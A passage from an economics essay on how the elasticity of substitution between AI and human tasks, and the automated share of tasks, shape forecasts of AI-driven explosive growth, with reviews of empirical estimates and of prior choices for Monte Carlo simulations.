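| Erdil and Besiroglu, pessimistic | 25% | 16 | 64 |
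| Erdil and Besiroglu, realistic | 5–10% | 100–400 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Jones and Tonetti, illustration | 3% | 1,111 | 37,037 |

More data may not narrow this range for a long time. Besides the case with 3%, Jones and Tonetti simulate one in which machines eventually do everything and one in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. All three cases fit the same past American data. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, their growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes with full automation, but in the case with permanent human tasks it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the paths separate before 2060.

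### When the automated share keeps rising

A fixed α gives a fixed ceiling, but automation has been going on for centuries. If AI takes over tasks so that the human-only share, 1 − α, shrinks at a constant rate g per year, the ceiling grows at rate g/(1 − σ), because the human workforce concentrates on fewer tasks.

Aghion and colleagues use this result to show that steady growth is possible with σ below one and no other source of technical progress. In their example the automated share approaches 100%, but labour still receives about two thirds of income because the few tasks left to people are so valuable.

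The table shows how fast the ceiling grows at two of the automation rates that Jones and Tonetti measured, 1.7% a year for private business and 4.2% for the computer industry. The last column shows how fast the human-only share would have to shrink for the ceiling to grow by 30% a year (a log rate of 26.2%). All rates except the 30% are logarithmic.

| σ | Ceiling growth at g = 1.7% | Ceiling growth at g = 4.2% | g needed for explosive growth |
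|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4% | 6.0% | 18.4% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| 2/3 | 5.1% | 12.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.83 | 10.0% | 24.7% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 17.0% | 42.0% | 2.6% |

Explosive growth is therefore possible with σ below one if automation is fast enough and AI input grows at least as fast as the ceiling. Growth accelerates whenever g rises. In the simulations by Jones and Tonetti, g rises because automation speeds up research, which speeds up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, the effect is slow and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Aghion and colleagues also find that growth accelerates when machines improve at a steady pace and automation is just fast enough to keep capital's share of income constant.

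Growth speeds up even more if AI takes over a fixed number of tasks each year instead of a fixed fraction of what remains. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that automating the last tasks is worth far more than automating the early ones, because each removes a tighter bottleneck. If AI takes over 1% of the original tasks every year and σ = 2/3, the ceiling grows by 3% a year at the start, 6% when half the tasks are left and 30% when a tenth are left. This is one of their two main reasons for doubting that slow automation would prevent explosive growth. The other is that going from AI's first effects on growth to full automation probably doesn't require enough extra computing power and data to slow automation that much. Jones instead takes the high value of the last tasks as a reason to expect the large gains late, since they arrive only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

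Uncertainty about g matters more at longer horizons. Suppose that, whatever the horizon, the forecaster believes g follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2% a year. The automated share after T years then follows Beta(1, 50/T), so b falls as the horizon lengthens. At σ = 2/3, the mean ceiling is 2.5 times L after 10 years and 10 times L after 15 years. From 16.7 years on, the mean is infinite, although the median at 16.7 years is only twice L.

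### Why α and σ depend on each other

The simplest Monte Carlo simulation draws α and σ independently. That assumption can matter more than the choice of either distribution. Suppose α is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, and σ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8. The four possible ceilings are 4, 32, 100 and 100,000 times L. If the draws are independent, the mean ceiling is about 25,000 times L. The mean falls to 66 times L if a high α always comes with a low σ, and rises to about 50,000 times L if a high α always comes with a high σ.

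One link between them is a matter of accounting. An economy's current spending on AI is at least roughly observable, and the values of α, σ and X that a forecaster uses have to reproduce it. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, the ratio of AI's cost share s to labour's is

s/(1 − s) = (α/(1 − α))^(1/σ) (X/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

which Aghion and colleagues derive for capital and labour. Solving for α shows how the implied share changes with σ. If AI receives 2% of spending and X = L, then α is 12.5% at σ = 0.5, 6.9% at σ = 2/3 and about 2.9% at σ = 0.9. This is the Baumol effect again: when tasks are strong complements, AI can do many of them and still receive little money.

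Raising σ to 0.9 while keeping α at 12.5% changes the model's account of the present as well as its forecast. AI would already receive 10% of spending, and unlimited AI on the tasks it already performs would multiply today's output by 2.7. With α recalibrated to 2.9%, the same unlimited supply would raise output by only 20%. At σ = 0.5 and α = 12.5%, it would raise output by 2%. Jones and Tonetti get the same 2% for software, which accounts for about 2% of American GDP, from the formula (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)), which uses the cost share s directly and so doesn't require counting tasks.

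Recalibration also requires an estimate of today's AI input. If X were 10L instead of L, the implied α would be 31% at σ = 0.5 but only 3.7% at σ = 0.9. A sensible procedure is to draw σ first, solve for today's α, and then simulate how much of the remaining human work AI will take over.

Past growth also limits which combinations of σ and automation rate are plausible. At σ = 0.9, an automation rate of 1.7% a year would have raised the ceiling by 17% a year since 1950, which did not happen. Even at σ = 0.5, the calculations by Jones and Tonetti imply that people's own productivity and other technology together declined by at least 0.9% a year. Either σ is low or past automation was slower than they measured, so a simulation that pairs a high σ with their rate contradicts the historical record.

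The measured elasticity between capital and labour also depends on the order in which AI takes over tasks. Firms automate a task when machines become cheaper than workers at it, so they start with the tasks where machines have the greatest advantage. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks already automated and also automate some new tasks. As Jones and Tonetti note, automating new tasks raises the measured elasticity above σ, the elasticity between tasks. If machines do the remaining tasks badly, a further fall in price leads firms to automate few of them, and the measured elasticity drops towards σ. An elasticity estimated while automation is easy may therefore be too high for an economy in which AI has already taken over the easy tasks.

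The elasticity between tasks, σ, could also fall if the last human tasks are the ones that other work can least substitute for. As a rough guide, the ceiling formula gives 1,024 times L when α = 50% and σ = 0.9, and 1,000 times L when α = 90% and σ = 2/3. This fall in σ would cancel the whole gain in the ceiling from automating another 40% of tasks. If σ stayed at 0.9, the ceiling at α = 90% would be 10 billion times L. Nobody has measured how σ changes as automation advances, so the size of this effect is a guess.

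*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines learn tasks from the data that production generates. In this model, σ helps to determine the long-run α. When tasks are complements or weak substitutes, firms direct capital towards tasks with little data, and the economy approaches full automation. When tasks are strong substitutes, tasks with plentiful data can attract more capital and generate still more data, so automation may stay confined to a small set of tasks. High α and high σ would again tend not to occur together, but here a low σ leads to full automation, which removes the ceiling.

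High values of α and σ could instead tend to occur together. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that several of these uncertainties may depend on the general problem-solving ability of many AI systems working together. More capable systems would perform more tasks and also find more ways around the tasks they cannot perform. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn that treating the arguments against explosive growth as independent overstates the chance that at least one succeeds, because several depend on a low σ. This warning also applies to simulations.

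Tadepalli draws all inputs independently, including σ and the inputs that determine how fast AI's share of research tasks grows, because they come from unrelated data sources. That is a good reason to expect unrelated measurement errors, but the quantities themselves can still depend on each other. *GATE* has an optional setting for uncertainty about how computing power translates into automated tasks, which covers α but not its relationship with σ. The accounting link is the only one whose direction is clear for a given AI input, and forecasters can impose it exactly. For the others, the best available check is to run the simulation with both positive and negative dependence and report how much the mean changes.

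## Evidence used to choose a range for the elasticity

AI does not yet do enough of the economy's work for anyone to observe how well its output substitutes for work that only people can do. Forecasters therefore borrow elasticities that economists have estimated for other pairs: capital and labour, skilled and unskilled workers, food and other goods, and computing power and researchers. These estimates run from about zero to above 10, so the choice of pair can matter more than the precision of its estimate.

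### How economists estimate an elasticity

Most of the estimates rely on the idea that firms choose the cheapest mix of inputs. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms use more machines per worker, and σ measures the size of that response. If w is the wage and r is the cost of renting a unit of capital, the relationship is

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) ln(A_K/A_L) + constant

where K is capital, L is labour, and A_K and A_L are the productivity of each. With data on quantities and prices, an economist can estimate σ as the slope of ln(K/L) against ln(w/r). But nobody observes A_K/A_L directly. If machines improve during the same years in which they get cheaper, the economist may mistake part of the effect of better machines for an effect of lower prices.

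### Capital and labour

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collects 3,186 estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour from 121 studies, which use differences in prices and input use between countries, between industries or over time. The average is 0.9 if each study gets the same weight, which is close enough to one that many economists are comfortable using the Cobb-Douglas function.

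Gechert and colleagues argue that publication bias accounts for much of this figure. Without this bias, the size of an estimate should be unrelated to its margin of error. But if researchers and journals prefer positive, statistically significant results, a study with noisy data gets published only when its estimate happens to be large, so large estimates and large errors appear together. The data show this pattern, and correcting for it lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.5.

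They then give more weight to studies with better methods, which lowers the average to 0.3, with 0.6 as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. They concede that "best practice" is subjective, but they can arrive at 0.3 just by favoring comparisons between industries over comparisons between countries, and studies that use information on the return to capital as well as wages.

With half the tasks automated, lowering the elasticity σ from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts the output ceiling from 1,024 times L to 2.7 times L. The lowest value that growth models usually borrow from this literature is 0.5, which is at least as high as the average corrected for publication bias. Davidson's best guess is slightly above the upper end of the interval.

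A newer paper, *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), separates software from other capital. It studies nine broad industries in 12 countries over 1998–2007 and 2011–2019, and estimates σ from how each input's share of costs changed as relative prices changed. The estimates are 0.54 between capital and labour, 0.82 between information technology and all other inputs, and 0.39 between software alone and all other inputs. When the paper separates three kinds of capital from labour, every elasticity is between 0.38 and 0.89. Its figures imply that software made up only about 2% of costs in these industries, so the estimate of 0.39 describes small changes in a small input.

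The main objection to using any of these numbers for AI is that they mix substitution between tasks, which the AI forecasts need, with substitution within tasks. Bontadini and colleagues give the example of a video of dancing, which requires somebody to dance and somebody to write the code that turns the performance into a broadcast. Software can replace the programmer within the coding task, and the producer can substitute between tasks by using more elaborate effects to make up for less dancing. Data on whole industries show only the combined effect of both kinds of substitution.

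If machines replace people perfectly within each task and keep doing the same tasks, the combination equals the elasticity between tasks. Bontadini and colleagues consider this a very strong assumption. If firms also automate new tasks as machines get cheaper, that raises the estimate, and even 0.3 would be too high for the elasticity between tasks. That elasticity could be well above 0.3 only if machines and people have been poor substitutes within tasks. This may be true of many older machines, but the AI forecasts assume that AI can substitute well for people within tasks.

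### Skilled and unskilled labour

In a 2025 study for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett used skilled and unskilled labour as a stand-in for remote and in-person work, because jobs that require a degree can more often be done from home. He cites a meta-analysis of 682 estimates, most of them between 1 and 3, from 72 studies, and infers that the true value is closer to 4 after allowing for publication bias. *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2024) gives a mean of 4, a lower bound of 2, and smaller values for developing countries.

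The correction raises σ here, although it lowered σ for capital and labour, because researchers usually estimate 1/σ for skill substitution. They look at how the wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers changes as skilled workers become more common, and the slope of that relationship is −1/σ. Publication bias towards large, significant effects exaggerates 1/σ, which makes σ look too small. Random errors in the measured supply of skilled workers flatten the slope and make σ look too large. The 2024 analysis finds that publication bias has the larger effect.

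An earlier version of the analysis reached the opposite conclusion. In *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues used 729 estimates from 76 studies. The estimates averaged 1.9, and the researchers concluded that both biases had pushed this average up. Their corrected value for the United States was 0.6 to 0.9. Treating publication bias differently in much the same literature was therefore enough to move the estimate of σ from below one to well above one.

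Economists also disagree about what the slope means. If a larger supply of skilled workers leads firms to develop technology that suits those workers, the slope in one standard model is σ − 2 instead of −1/σ. A slope of −0.25 then implies that σ is 1.75, not 4.

Whichever number is right, it is probably too high for AI, because both groups are people and can do many of the same tasks. A graduate can work in a warehouse if the pay is good enough, but an AI system without a capable robot can't. Estimates are higher when the two groups are more alike. *The Elasticity of Substitution between Native and Immigrant Labor* (Kantova, Havranek and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1,091 estimates from 41 studies and finds that correcting for publication bias raises σ between native and immigrant workers from about 13 to about 22. Its preferred estimate is 17.

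### Food and other goods

Barnett takes 0.5, a common value for the elasticity between food and other goods, as a pessimistic lower bound for the elasticity between remote and in-person work. He reasons that a starving person gains little from more housing or transport, so few pairs of goods should be harder to substitute.

The evidence for the elasticity is thin. It comes from a study of monetary policy in developing countries by Anand and colleagues (2015), who needed a value for consumers close to subsistence and chose figures between 0.34 and 0.6, apparently by judgement. The long decline in food's share of spending does not determine the elasticity either, because it reflects rising incomes as well as cheaper food. People spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, even when prices stay the same.

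0.5 is also doubtful as a lower bound, because firms may find substitution harder than households do. Atalay (2017) estimated that the elasticity between the materials and services that American industries buy from each other is close to zero. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in an influential model of how shocks spread between industries, assumed 0.9 between the products that consumers buy, 0.5 between a firm's purchased inputs and its own labour and capital, and 0.001 between the purchased inputs. These low values probably apply best over a few years. Over decades, firms can redesign products and processes, which should make substitution easier.

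### Research computing and research labour

Forecasts of automated AI research require an estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers' labor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated it from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The paper compared each company's computing power per employee with the ratio of its wages to the rental price of computing power.

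Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose. In the baseline version, this gives σ = 2.58, which implies that computing and researchers are strong substitutes.

The alternative version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models. The input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research computing power divided by the amount it uses to train its models. Models grew so fast that the cost of one large experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. If companies spend a growing share of their budget on experiments as these become more expensive relative to researchers, the two inputs are complements. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically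 indistinguishable from zero.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with several changes to the data and method.

| Variant | σ, computing power as input | σ, large experiments as input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Excluding 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
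| Local wages used to isolate outside changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar across the variants, but changing how they calculate computing prices lowers the baseline estimate to 0.89, a value at which the two inputs are complements. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it cannot rule out a value below one.

The weakest part of the data is research computing power, which the companies do not publish. Whitfill and Wu assume that it is always one third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of large experiments is therefore constant across companies and years, so the alternative version is an attempt to estimate the effect of an input that never varies in the data. Training computing power also appears on both sides of that equation, which helps to explain why it accounts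 for 98% of the variation.

The baseline version has better data, but adding training computing power to its equation lowers σ from 2.58 to −0.10. If the baseline were correct, this addition should not change σ. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions, and the evidence is too weak to justify a choice.

### Barnett's study of remote work

Barnett asks how the economy would change if AI could do all remote work, meaning anything that can be done from home with a computer and an internet connection, while robots lagged behind. This study is closer to the AI forecasts than the others are, because it tries to separate work that AI could soon do from work that would still need people.

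Barnett asked GPT-4o to label every task in the US Department of Labor's occupational database and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. A widely cited earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that 37% of American jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, could be done entirely from home. In Barnett's data, the top five tasks can all be done remotely in only 13% of occupations, and the top three in only 18%. He suggests that Dingel and Neiman used a lower standard, asking what people could manage from home in a pandemic.

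Barnett uses the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence about the elasticity. About a third of American workers moved to remote work, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that fall came from people leaving work. He argues that output should have fallen much further if remote and in-person work were strong complements. Fitting the production function to American data since 2008 gives σ = 12.9. He warns that the exact figure should be taken "with a huge grain of salt" because the model is not robust and covers a single country, but he still thinks the data support a value far above one.

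Barnett suggests that output may instead have held up because many people who normally work in person can do their jobs almost as well from home. The remote share would then be much higher than it looks, and σ could be low. He says it barely matters which explanation is right, since a higher remote share would let AI take over more work. But the size of the effect does depend on it. At σ = 0.5, output could rise tenfold only if AI took over at least 68% of all tasks, twice the share he measured. He also notes that official statistics may have missed a fall in quality, for example when doctors replaced appointments with video calls.

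Because his estimates differ so much, he presents two scenarios instead of one forecast. Both assume that remote work starts at 34% of the total, that its supply increases by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and that half of the displaced remote workers move to other jobs. He estimates that ten billion digital workers would need the equivalent of about 250 million Nvidia H100 chips, which he considers possible in the early 2030s.

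| Scenario | σ | Output with 100 times the remote work | Output with 1,000 times the remote work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.5 | 1.9 times today's | 1.9 times today's |
| Optimistic | 10 | 31 times today's | 303 times today's |

The figures in the table come from applying his production function to these assumptions. They match his summary, in which output roughly doubles in the pessimistic scenario and grows more than tenfold in the optimistic one. Over ten years, a doubling means growth of 7% a year. A tenfold rise means 26%, still below the usual threshold for explosive growth, and a 31-fold rise would mean 41%.

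Barnett considers the optimistic scenario more likely. He thinks a tenfold expansion is probable and a hundredfold one possible, partly because his model leaves out any acceleration of research. However, the pessimistic scenario uses an assumed elasticity for food, and the optimistic scenario uses an elasticity similar in size to an estimate he distrusts.

### Objections to Barnett's estimate

In a published comment, a critic raised two main objections to the study, one of them about the pandemic data. The tasks that moved online were the ones people could most easily do from home, so they give little information about other tasks. Heavy US government spending to support the economy also kept output higher than it would otherwise have been. Both problems make σ look too high.

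Using the pandemic as evidence about AI has a further problem. An accountant who worked from home was still doing the same task, and the amount of accounting relative to nursing or building may hardly have changed. The pandemic is therefore mainly evidence about whether people could do a task in a different place, whereas the AI forecasts depend on whether a thousand times more accounting can make up for a shortage of nursing.

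The critic also objects that even a correct estimate of today's elasticity may be useless for predicting the effect of a very large change. The comment illustrates this with an economy that has an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm. Remote work makes up 99% of the accounting firm's costs and 1% of the bricklaying firm's. Each firm needs remote and in-person work in almost fixed proportions, with an elasticity of 0.01, but customers can easily switch between the two firms' products, with an elasticity of 10.

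When remote work gets a little cheaper, accounting gets cheaper and customers switch to it, so the economy uses much more remote work. An economist measuring the whole economy at that point would find an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 9.6. But once customers buy almost nothing except accounting, they can't switch any further, and the small amount of in-person work that accounting requires limits output. The measured elasticity then falls below one. A thousandfold increase in remote work raises output about 50-fold, compared with about 300-fold if σ stayed at 10.

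In a more extreme version, remote work makes up 75% of one firm's costs and 25% of the other's, and the elasticity between their products is 44. The economy starts with σ = 10.1, but output never rises above about 2.3 times its initial level.

These examples show that a high elasticity today is compatible with a low ceiling, but not that a low ceiling is likely. If the elasticity were 10 both within and between firms, it would remain 10 however much remote work the economy had. The 2.3-fold result also depends on an unusual combination of values, 0.01 within firms and 44 between them. However, Atalay's estimates make very low elasticities plausible at some stages of production, and a few such stages are enough to create a bottleneck if they are unavoidable.

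The argument also weakens the case for low elasticities. Estimates of 0.3 or 0.5 for capital and labour come from much smaller changes in relative prices than the forecasts involve, and substitution could get easier when the changes are larger.

The critic also pointed out that Barnett treats all tasks as equally valuable, although remote work tends to pay more. Replacing his 34% with Dingel and Neiman's estimate of 46%, which is a share of wages, would raise output in the pessimistic scenario from 1.9 to 2.6 times today's level. Barnett corrected an error in the starting values of his graphs after the critic reported it, and he added the movement of displaced workers into other jobs. These changes do not answer either of the two main objections, and he kept σ = 0.5 and σ = 10 as his two scenarios.

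### The range each source supports

The table gives the values of σ that each body of evidence can reasonably support for the inputs it covers, and the output ceiling those values would imply if AI performed half of all tasks.

| Inputs | Source | Range for σ | Output ceiling (× L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour | Gechert and colleagues | 0.3–0.6 | 2.7–5.7 |
| Capital or software and other inputs | Bontadini and colleagues | 0.39–0.82 | 3.1–47 |
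| Skilled and unskilled labour | *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* | 2–4 | none |
| Skilled and unskilled labour, earlier version | Havranek and colleagues | 0.6–0.9 | 5.7–1,024 |
| Food and other goods | Anand and colleagues | 0.34–0.6 | 2.9–5.7 |
| Research computing and research labour | Whitfill and Wu | 0–2.6 | 2 to none |
| Remote and in-person work | Barnett | 0.5–10 | 4 to none |

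The capital–labour estimates deserve the most weight for the economy as a whole, because they draw on the most data and concern machines replacing people. They suggest values well below one. The other sources are better reasons to keep the range wide than to move its centre.

None of these estimates measures substitution between tasks that AI performs and tasks that only people can do. To measure that, an economist would have to know which tasks belong in each group and observe output as the amount of AI work increased while the amount of human work stayed the same. In the capital–labour data, tasks shift between machines and people as prices change, so the groups don't stay fixed.

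The research estimates can't simply be used as estimates of Tadepalli's σ, even though both concern research. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research work before 2025, so the computing power in their data runs experiments and humans do all the thinking. An AI that replaced researchers would add to the labour side of their equation. Tadepalli's σ instead describes how well the work of AI researchers can replace the research tasks that people still do.

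The model in Chen and Meng's *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (2026) comes closer in theory. It includes an elasticity between tasks and lets AI add to workers' output on some of them. Chen and Meng choose the model's parameters to match six statistics, but this calibration does not establish whether the elasticity is above one, and they call its value an unresolved empirical question. The closest direct estimate is probably the 0.39 for software, but its data end in 2019, before firms could buy the AI systems that the forecasts are about.

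## Turning estimates into a probability distribution

Two forecasters can accept the same range for σ and still publish very different forecasts, because a range doesn't specify how likely each value inside it is. They also have to decide where the distribution stops and how to handle studies that disagree. Some of these choices change the forecast several-fold.

### The choice of scale

Chen uses σ = 1 as the main setting and tests values from 0.5 to 2. A forecaster with no reason to favour any part of this range might make every value of σ equally likely. Two thirds of the probability would then lie above one, where tasks are substitutes, because the interval from 1 to 2 is twice as long as the interval from 0.5 to 1. In terms of the substitution parameter ρ, the same range runs from −1 to 0.5, and tasks are substitutes when ρ is above zero. Making every value of ρ equally likely puts only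 one third of the probability there. Spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of σ puts half of it there.

A uniform prior on ρ is also uniform on 1/σ, since ρ = 1 − 1/σ. The implied density of σ is proportional to 1/σ², so it is 16 times as high at σ = 0.5 as at σ = 2.

The table shows the consequences if output starts at L and, 20 years later, AI performs half of all tasks and AI input is 1,000 times the workforce.

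| Prior is even in | Chance that σ > 1 | Median output | Mean output | Chance of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 67% | 192L | 218L | 50% |
| log of σ | 50% | 63L | 153L | 34% |
| ρ (or 1/σ) | 33% | 17L | 96L | 20% |

The median differs by a factor of 11 between the top and bottom rows, but the mean differs by a factor of only 2.3, because most of the mean comes from values near σ = 2, which all three priors include. A forecaster who reports the median to avoid depending on the upper tail therefore depends more on the choice of scale.

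The chance that σ exceeds one also depends on the bottom of the range. Extending the range from 0.5 down to 0.09 adds only values whose output ceilings lie between 2 and 4 times L, so it should hardly affect anyone's view of AI. But it moves the bottom of the range for ρ from −1 to −10, and with an even prior on ρ, the chance that σ exceeds one falls from 33% to 5%. With an even prior on σ, it falls from 67% to 52%. The choice of scale matters less when the range is narrower. Chen cites estimates of 0.8 to 1.5 for earlier automation technologies. Over that range, the chance is 71% with an even prior on σ and 57% with an even prior on ρ.

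Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) explains that someone who knows little about a quantity knows equally little about its reciprocal and its logarithm, yet a prior that is uniform on one of these scales is not uniform on the others. The statistician Harold Jeffreys held that conclusions should not depend on the scale, and *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) adopts this principle. *Analysis of multichannel measurements of rare processes with uncertain expected background* (2013) disagrees, arguing that no prior stays the same under every change of scale and that there is no strong reason why one should.

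Jeffreys also gave a rule for deriving a prior from the experiment that will produce the data. For σ, the resulting prior depends on which regression is used, so the disagreement remains. The rule gives a flat prior on σ in the regressions for capital and labour, where the slope is σ, and a flat prior on 1/σ in the usual regressions for skilled and unskilled labour, where the slope is −1/σ.

Weak data leave the chance that σ exceeds one dependent on the choice of prior. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates the elasticity between tasks at 1.17 with a standard error of 1.64, too imprecise to distinguish it from zero. Updating on this estimate leaves the chance that σ exceeds one at 67% under the even prior on σ, and raises the chance from 33% to 34% under the even prior on ρ.

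### Where the prior stops

Some forecasters avoid the question of whether tasks are substitutes by capping their prior for the elasticity below one. Tadepalli caps it at 0.83, the top of the range in *GATE*. The cap had to be below one because Tadepalli's model assumes that tasks are complements, but 0.9 or 0.95 would also have met that requirement. Tadepalli acknowledges that no estimate of this elasticity exists, so there is no measurement to help choose between these caps.

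The table shows what different caps on σ imply if σ is equally likely to take any value from zero up to the cap and AI performs half of all tasks.

| Cap on σ | Median ceiling (× L) | Mean ceiling (× L) | Mean output when X = 1,000L (× L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 27 | 6.8 |
| 0.95 | 3.7 | 4,700 | 8.5 |

Raising the cap on the elasticity from 0.83 to 0.9 barely moves the median, but values between 0.83 and 0.9 hold 8% of the probability and contribute 77% of the new mean ceiling. The mean ceiling therefore depends heavily on the choice of cap, which a forecaster who reports only the median would miss.

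The last column is much steadier, because AI input of 1,000L is far too little to bring output near the highest ceilings. A forecaster who models AI input explicitly can therefore set a high cap without producing absurd averages. One who uses the ceiling itself needs to justify the cap and show the result for at least one other value.

### Log-uniform draws and mixtures

Another common choice is to draw the size of ρ from a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to each doubling within its range. According to the foundation Coefficient Giving's summary of his report, Davidson samples inputs by spreading half the probability log-uniformly between a conservative value and his best guess, and the other half log-uniformly between his best guess and an aggressive value. His best guess is then the median, and no draw falls outside the range.

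A distribution that produces only positive values is convenient for quantities that must be positive, such as the computing power needed to train a system. But ρ can be negative or positive, so a forecaster using such a distribution has to fix its sign before drawing its size. If the best guess is −0.5, every draw is negative. Moving the most aggressive value of ρ from −0.125 to −0.0125 raises σ from 0.89 to 0.988, and moving it closer to zero brings σ closer to one without reaching it. The forecaster has therefore given substitutes (σ above one) a probability of zero without deciding that they are impossible.

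The opposite mistake is also possible. *Supercharging Simulation-Based Inference for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) describes a standard test problem in which a program has to learn someone's preferences between bundles of goods. The prior makes every ρ between 0 and 1 equally likely, which excludes all complements because ρ = 0 corresponds to σ = 1. The paper nevertheless presents this as the full range from perfect substitutes to goods that people use only in fixed proportions, which would require ρ to go to minus infinity. The error does little harm in a test of statistical methods, but in a growth forecast it would remove the ceiling from every draw.

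A mixture avoids both mistakes. The forecaster assigns a probability to tasks being substitutes, then chooses separate distributions for the complements and substitutes cases. For example, suppose tasks are complements and −ρ is log-uniform between 0.125 and 2, so that σ runs from 0.33 to 0.89 with a median of two thirds. If half the tasks are automated and AI input is 1,000 times the workforce L, median output is 7.5L and mean output is 10.9L. Giving substitutes a 10% probability, with ρ uniform between 0 and 0.5, raises the median only to 9L but the mean to 36L.

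The choice of scale still matters within each part of the mixture, but less. If σ rather than ρ is spread evenly in the substitutes case, mean output is 42L instead of 36L. Doubling the probability of substitutes to 20% raises the mean to 61L. The result now depends mostly on that probability, which a reader can find and dispute. It is still a judgement, because estimates of σ for different pairs of inputs fall on both sides of 1.

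### Combining studies that disagree

Whitfill and Wu obtained two estimates of the elasticity between computing power and research labour, 2.58 and −0.10, from two versions of their model. Forecasters could combine them in several ways, and the table applies the results to the production formula with half the tasks automated and X = 1,000L. This is only an illustration, because the estimates do not measure substitution between tasks.

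| Method | σ | Output (× L) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.24 | 186 |
| Average weighted by precision | 0.49 | 3.9 |
| Both versions kept separate | 0 or 2.58 | 2 or 660 |

Both averages are more than three standard errors from either of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, which have standard errors of 0.34 and 0.18. Weighting by precision is the standard way to combine repeated measurements of the same quantity. Here it gives a standard error of 0.16, which makes the result look better established than either estimate. But the method assumes that both versions of the model are right, and at most one can be.

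Cai distinguishes parameter uncertainty, where a number has a fixed but unknown value, from structural uncertainty, which comes from the simplifications in the model. Averaging can reduce parameter uncertainty. Structural uncertainty is better handled by keeping the models separate, giving each a weight, and reporting the forecast under each one as well as the combined forecast. The weights will usually be based on judgement, as they would be here, because the data are too weak to choose between the models.

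A similar problem arises when forecasters combine the opinions of experts. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues asked economists for five percentiles of long-run growth in output per person and averaged the 13 complete answers percentile by percentile. They also tried another method of combining the answers, which made little difference. For σ the difference could be large. Suppose one expert's 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.3 and 0.5, and another's are 1.5 and 2.5. The averages are 0.9 and 1.5, so the combined distribution puts most of its probability where neither expert puts much. A mixture, which draws from each expert's distribution half the time, would preserve the disagreement.

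Tadepalli's treatment of a different input shows how easily combining estimates can hide disagreement between them. Four sources estimate how fast AI becomes more efficient at a fixed task, at rates of 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 a year in log terms. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others, then draws from a single distribution centred on the weighted average, 0.92. Its spread is the average of the sources' own margins of error and doesn't depend on how far apart the estimates are. The lowest estimate is almost six standard deviations below the centre, so values near it are almost never drawn, although it has a sixth of the weight. A mixture of four distributions, one for each source, would draw values near it about a sixth of the time.

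Sources may also rely on the same evidence. Gillingham and colleagues had five recent studies of the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, some of which used the same data. Treating the studies as independent would have made the combined result too precise, and the researchers could not measure the overlap, so they used one study and checked the results against the others. The σ values of 0.5 to 0.67 in models of AI-driven growth also come largely from the same literature on capital and labour, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

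### What the spread between studies measures

Published estimates differ for several reasons, and only some of them concern uncertainty about the elasticity in the forecast, so a histogram of the estimates is a poor prior. Some of the variation is random error, some reflects real differences between industries, countries and periods, and some comes from the choice of method. Kantova and colleagues found that estimates of the elasticity between native and immigrant workers differ mainly with the size of the region studied, the level of detail in the data and whether the sample contains only workers with little experience. A study of one city and a study of a whole country can therefore give different estimates and both be right.

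The confidence interval around the average has the opposite defect. It measures how precisely economists know the average, which can be very precise even if individual cases vary widely. For a new case, the variance is approximately

(standard error of the average)² + τ²

where τ is the standard deviation of the true elasticity from one case to another, after removing random error. Take the preferred estimate of 0.3 for capital and labour, whose upper limit of 0.6 implies a standard error of about 0.15. If the elasticity were the same everywhere (τ = 0), a normal distribution would put the chance that σ exceeds one at less than 1 in 500,000. With τ = 0.2 the chance is about 0.3%, and with τ = 0.3 about 2%. Even this assumes that AI is a typical new case from the same population as the machines in the data. A forecaster who doubts that should widen the distribution further, and no statistic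 from the old studies can determine by how much.

### Publication bias

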